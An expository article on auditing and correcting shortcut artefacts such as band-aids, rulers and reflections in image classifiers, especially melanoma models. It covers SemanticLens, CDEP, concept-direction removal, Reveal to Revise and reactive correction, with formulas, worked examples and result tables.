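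### Searching a network by meaning

SemanticLens looks for such artefacts inside the network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes three steps for each channel:

1. Collect the images that activate the channel most (20 for the skin classifier) and crop each to the part that mattered, using concept relevance propagation.
2. Run the crops through a vision-language model, which turns each one into a vector, and average the vectors.
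3. Measure how much the channel contributes to each of the network's predictions.

If $E_k$ is the set of crops for channel $k$ and $F$ is the vision-language model, the second step computes

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

The same model can turn text into vectors, so a user can search the channels by typing a phrase. The score for phrase $t$ is

$$a_{k,t} = s(\vartheta_t, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k)$$

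where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\vartheta_0$ is the vector for an empty phrase, such as "an image of". Suppose a channel has a similarity of 0.30 with "band-aid", 0.24 with "ragged border" and 0.25 with the empty phrase. The scores are 0.05 and −0.01, so "ragged border" describes the channel less well than a phrase with no content.

The program labels a network by giving each channel the best-fitting phrase from a list, or no label if nothing fits. It compares two networks by matching each channel in one with the most similar channel in the other and averaging the similarities. In one comparison, a briefly trained network used the same mop-like feature to recognise mops and Komondors, dogs with white, corded coats. A network of the same design trained for longer had a separate feature for the dogs.

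The labels aren't especially reliable. In the SemanticLens paper's test of label quality, the best version of SemanticLens scored 0.54 and an earlier program, CLIP-Dissect, scored 0.59, with overlapping margins of error.

The researchers followed up a suspicious label in an audit of ImageNet's "ox" class. They found influential channels for palm trees, carts and Indian people, and generated pictures of these things without an ox. When a picture contained only one of them, the network's "ox" score separated it from real photographs of oxen almost perfectly (AUC above 0.98), so testing each concept separately would have made the network's reliance on them look negligible. But for pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five answers more than half of the time.

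### The ABCDE audit

Dermatologists look for melanoma using the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). The SemanticLens paper turned the rule into phrases such as "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border", "blue-white veil", "large lesion" and "crusty surface", and added others for different skin conditions and for artefacts. It then used these phrases, with a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, to search a VGG16 network that distinguishes melanoma from everything else.

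Some channels matched medical signs, including blue-white veils and irregular streaks for melanoma and regular borders for benign lesions. But channel 508 matched "blue coloured band-aid", channel 272 "red skin" and channel 403 "measurement scale bar". The band-aid and red-skin concepts contributed strongly to the answer "other", while rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". The researchers labelled 40 of the layer's 512 channels as artefacts.

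The audit can't cover all five criteria equally well. A single photograph can't show "evolving", which refers to change over time, so the audit has to use phrases such as "crusty" and "bleeding" instead. Diameter is also hard to judge from a close-up crop, and a channel that matches "large lesion" may only be responding to lesions that fill the frame.

### How clear a channel's meaning is

An audit is only useful if the channels have recognisable meanings. SemanticLens measures clarity as the average similarity between all pairs of a channel's $n$ example crops, where $v_i$ is the vector for crop $i$:

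$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} s(v_i, v_j)$$

Suppose a channel has four crops, three of band-aids and one of a fingernail. If the band-aids have a similarity of 1 with each other and 0 with the fingernail, three of the six pairs match and the clarity is 0.5. With two band-aids and two fingernails, only two pairs match and the clarity falls to 0.33.

A second measure, polysemanticity, estimates whether a channel has more than one meaning. The program sorts the crops into two groups, averages each group and subtracts the similarity of the two averages from 1. If the program separated band-aids from fingernails, both sets of four crops would get the maximum score of 1, so a single stray picture can raise the score as much as an even split.

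The SemanticLens researchers compared their measures with the judgements of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found correlations above 0.74. In a related task, people identified the odd one out of three sets of pictures 85.6% of the time, while a program using the vectors was right more than 97% of the time. The researchers kept only 59 of 108 sets of answers for that task, excluding people who often chose wrongly or whose ratings didn't show the expected relation between confidence and similarity. This probably improved the agreement. The pictures were of everyday objects, so the study doesn't show whether doctors would find the skin concepts clear.

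The skin classifier may have been unusually easy to audit because the researchers trained it with a penalty on its activations. In separate experiments, a much stronger penalty of this kind raised the average clarity of a ResNet34 network from 45% to 60% and lowered its polysemanticity from 92% to 67%. Most existing medical classifiers probably weren't trained this way.

### Deleting the channels

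The SemanticLens researchers compared switching off the 40 artefact channels with retraining the network. For the retraining, they removed the images with artefacts and pasted artificial artefacts onto random training images. Both corrections helped on test images without artefacts, where accuracy for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

The two methods differed much more when the researchers added artefacts to the test images. The network with deleted channels was still highly sensitive to them. When the researchers tinted the images red, its accuracy on non-melanoma images dropped by over 20%. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity. The channels that remained after deletion evidently also carried information about the artefacts.

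The drop is unexpected, because the audit had linked red skin to the answer "other", so a red tint should have helped with non-melanoma images. This may be because the tint covered the whole picture, including the lesion, whose colour is one of the ABCDE criteria. The test may therefore have measured more than the network's use of reddened skin.

### Penalising importance on the patches

Rieger and colleagues corrected their network during training and marked regions of the images instead of channels. A program divided each photograph into segments of similar colour and marked those that differed clearly from the skin. It could find the patches without human annotation because they are colourful and usually form their own segments. But the program compared the segments with a typical white person's skin tone, so on darker skin it might mark the skin itself.

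Their method, CDEP, resembles the "right reasons" penalty from Ross and colleagues but measures importance differently. It follows a group of pixels forward through the network and splits each class score into $\beta$, the group's contribution, and $\gamma$, everything else. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \rVert_1$$

Here $x_{i,S}$ is a group of pixels $S$ in image $i$, and $e_{i,S}$ is the contribution the user wants that group to have, which is 0 for a patch. If the score for "benign" is 5 and the patch contributes 3 of those 5, the penalty for that score is $3\lambda$ (ignoring a step that converts scores to probabilities).

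The table compares four ways of training the network. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| "Right reasons" penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
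| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but leaving out the images with patches did almost as well. The "right reasons" penalty may have done poorly partly because it needed so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to use small batches and couldn't try many settings.

Every network had a higher AUC on the full test set. The network that had never seen a patch in training improved by about as much as the others, so something other than using patches as a sign of benign lesions must explain the improvement. Perhaps the lesions beside patches are easier to recognise as benign. The table can't show how the networks classify a melanoma next to a patch, which is the dangerous case, because the collection contains no such image.

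Marking regions can work for these photographs because the patch lies beside the lesion, so the network can ignore it without losing any medical evidence. Rieger and colleagues found that marking regions also worked for the digits that had a grey square in one corner. CDEP and two other penalties raised accuracy from 60% to between 97% and 99%.

The coloured digits have no separate region to mark, so CDEP penalised the contributions of single pixels, which have a colour but no shape. Accuracy on digits with inverted colours rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, which was still poor, though neither of the other penalties got above the 10% expected from guessing. Reddened skin is more like the coloured digits than the corner squares, because the redness can extend into the lesion.

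### Removing a direction from the activations

A concept vector offers a way to correct artefacts that have no clear outline. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, compute such a vector, $v$, from images with and without an artefact and scale it to length 1. They then insert an operation into the network that replaces the activations $a$ with

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^{\mathsf{T}}(a - z)$$

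where $z$ is the average for images without the artefact. The operation measures how far an image lies from this average along $v$ and takes away exactly that much. It requires no further training of the network.

The operation is harmless only if everything else the network uses lies at right angles to $v$. To see why, suppose a layer has two activations, one for band-aids and one for irregular borders. The melanoma score is the second activation minus the first, and the network classifies an image as melanoma if the score is above 2. Benign images without a band-aid have average activations of (1, 1), which we use as $z$.

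| Image | Activations | Original score | Score after removing (1, 0) | Score after removing (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Melanoma | (1, 6) | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Melanoma beside a band-aid | (7, 6) | −1 | 5 | 1.5 |

The original network misses the melanoma beside the band-aid. Removing the exact band-aid direction, (1, 0), fixes this and changes nothing else. But if band-aids appear only on benign lesions, the examples with band-aids will also have fewer irregular borders, and the vector may tilt to something like (0.8, −0.6). Removing this direction makes the network miss both melanomas, including the one it previously recognised.

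Anders and colleagues also propose a version with further training, which adds the artefact's direction to the activations of random images from all classes so that the artefact no longer predicts any one class. In an early test on handwritten digits, they coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on similar test images, but when every test digit had the colour, accuracy fell to as little as 10% for some networks. After the extra training, all the networks did almost as well on the coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

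The artefact helps the classifier on ordinary test images, so a successful correction should slightly lower its accuracy on them. A better test is to add the artefact to images of every class. In some of their later experiments, Anders and colleagues added it by moving the activations along the same vector they used for the correction. They acknowledge that this shows the network ignores the vector, which is useful only if the vector represents the artefact correctly.

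### Reveal to Revise

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) combines these methods in a cycle of finding an artefact, locating it, correcting the network and testing it again. To find artefacts, the researchers look for unusual groups of heat maps with SpRAy and inspect individual channels with concept relevance propagation. They needed concept relevance propagation for hand X-rays used to estimate children's ages. Radiologists put a lead letter "L" beside the hand, and because the hands in the dataset are all scaled to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a young child's hand. The network was using the letter's size as a clue to age, but SpRAy found no group of heat maps that revealed this.

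To locate an artefact, the researchers multiply each activation by the matching entry in the artefact's concept vector $h$:

$$R(x) = a(x) \circ h$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation carries these values back to the pixels. The resulting heat map shows where the artefact is, and the researchers apply a cutoff to turn it into a mask. They use the mask in the penalties in place of hand-drawn outlines. They also use it to cut artefacts out of some images and paste them onto others, and to measure how much of a heat map falls on the artefacts.

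For correction, they compare CDEP, both of Anders and colleagues' methods, and a modified "right reasons" penalty:

$$\frac{|\nabla_x f(x)| \cdot M(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x f(x) \rVert\, \lVert M(x) \rVert}$$

where $f(x)$ is the score for the predicted class and $M(x)$ is the mask. The penalty is 0 if the gradient is zero everywhere inside the mask, and it is 1 if the gradient is equally strong throughout the mask and zero outside.

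The clearest test used an artificial artefact, text added to some training images of one class. The table gives the results for three networks as percentages.

| Network | Correction | Heat map's share on the text | Accuracy with text on every image | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3 | 19.1 | 86.9 |
| VGG-16 | "Right reasons" penalty | 12.0 | 32.4 | 85.4 |
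| VGG-16 | Removing the direction | 76.1 | 19.1 | 85.4 |
| VGG-16 | Adding the direction in training | 75.5 | 21.0 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6 | 35.6 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-18 | "Right reasons" penalty | 16.9 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Removing the direction | 33.6 | 34.4 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Adding the direction in training | 38.4 | 45.3 | 88.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9 | 30.2 | 90.8 |
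| EfficientNet-B0 | "Right reasons" penalty | 24.6 | 65.9 | 89.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Removing the direction | 62.5 | 29.8 | 90.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Adding the direction in training | 65.6 | 79.4 | 87.3 |

The penalty was the most consistent method, but its effect on VGG-16 shows that a better heat map doesn't guarantee correct classifications. The text's share of the heat map fell from 76.3% to 12.0%, yet the network still misclassified two thirds of the images with text. Pahde and colleagues suggest that retraining only the last layers wasn't enough for the network to learn another way of classifying the images.

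In EfficientNet-B0, by contrast, adding the direction during training raised accuracy on images with text from 30.2% to 79.4%, although the heat map fell on the text slightly more than before. Someone who judged the corrections by heat maps alone would have chosen the wrong method for this network and overestimated the improvement in VGG-16. Anders and colleagues had already warned that penalties on explanations might not correct how a network uses its input, because other researchers had shown that heat maps can change while predictions stay the same.

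The improvements were smaller for real band-aids. In VGG-16, the penalty lowered the band-aid's share of the heat map from 45.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy on images with a pasted band-aid rose from 71.5% to 74.4%, but accuracy on the original images fell from 80.1% to 78.0%. A pasted band-aid can also cover part of the lesion, so even a perfect correction might not make the model as accurate on those images as on the originals.

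Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin co-wrote the papers on SemanticLens, direction removal and Reveal to Revise, so much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Dembinsky and colleagues provide a useful outside check. In their comparison on pictures of clothes, the penalties also improved heat maps much more than accuracy.

### Damage to valid features

Removing the direction had little effect, good or bad, in the experiments with text. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found much larger side effects when they removed three directions from skin classifiers, for band-aids, skin markers and reflections. They compared removing the directions from every image with removing them only when the network predicted a diagnosis linked to the artefact or a detector found the artefact in the image.

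The table gives accuracy in percent on images without artefacts ("clean") and on test images to which the researchers had added a reflection.

| When the correction applies | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, reflection | VGG-16, clean | VGG-16, reflection | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 | 50.1 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| Always | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
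| Linked diagnosis predicted | 83.3 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| Artefact detected | 83.0 | 46.2 | 79.2 | 27.6 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
| Both | 83.0 | 50.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

Correcting every image lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images from 85.3% to 51.5% and its F1 score from 82.0% to 8.5%. A network that gave every image the most common diagnosis would get almost exactly these scores.

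The concept vectors help to explain the damage, because the vector for reflections also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches of skin, which may matter for a diagnosis. Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to images and measured how well different vectors matched the resulting change in activations. Ordinary vectors, taken from a linear classifier, had an average cosine similarity of at most 0.34 with this change, compared with up to 0.62 for pattern-based vectors, which follow the difference between averages. They used pattern-based vectors for the corrections, but these were still far from a perfect match.

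The damage can grow with the number of artefacts. In a test with computer-drawn birds, removing ten directions lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%. With both conditions in place, accuracy stayed at 93.3%.

Even if the vector represents a feature perfectly, suppressing that feature could cause harm if the network needs it to recognise another class. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that wrongly recognises horses by striped show-jumping hurdles but needs stripes to recognise zebras. A correction that depends on the predicted class can suppress stripes only when the network predicts a horse.

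The conditions protect clean images, but they can also prevent needed corrections. For VGG-16, correcting every image raised accuracy on images with reflections from 20.1% to 56.8%, while correcting only when both conditions were met raised it to just 27.4%. The conditions can also be wrong, such as when a detector misses a reflection.

### Correcting one artefact after another

A network that can no longer use one artefact may start to rely on another, as earlier work cited by Bareeva and colleagues found in networks with several shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues therefore ran their cycle three times on VGG-16, penalising the use of skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers. They kept each earlier penalty in place so that the network wouldn't relearn the earlier artefacts.

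| Artefact | Share of heat map before | Share after all three cycles | Accuracy with artefact before | Accuracy with artefact after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin marker | 18.4% | 14.6% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Band-aid | 45.5% | 15.7% | 71.5% | 74.5% |
| Ruler | 24.2% | 8.5% | 68.7% | 71.8% |

Accuracy on the original images fell only from 80.1% to 79.9%. The first correction also slightly reduced the share of the heat map on the other two artefacts, perhaps because the network represents the artefacts with some of the same channels. But when the researchers penalised rulers in the last cycle, the skin marker's share rose again from 12.8% to 14.6%, even though the marker had its own penalty.

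More of the search for artefacts is becoming automatic. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) looks for them in groups of similar explanations and in the concepts inside the network, using heart recordings as well as images. In one case, images containing pacemakers formed an outlying group, and some of the network's concepts focused on the pacemakers. A person still has to decide whether such a feature is an artefact, which isn't always obvious in medicine. A pacemaker, for example, is a poor sign of some diseases but is evidence that the patient has had a heart problem.
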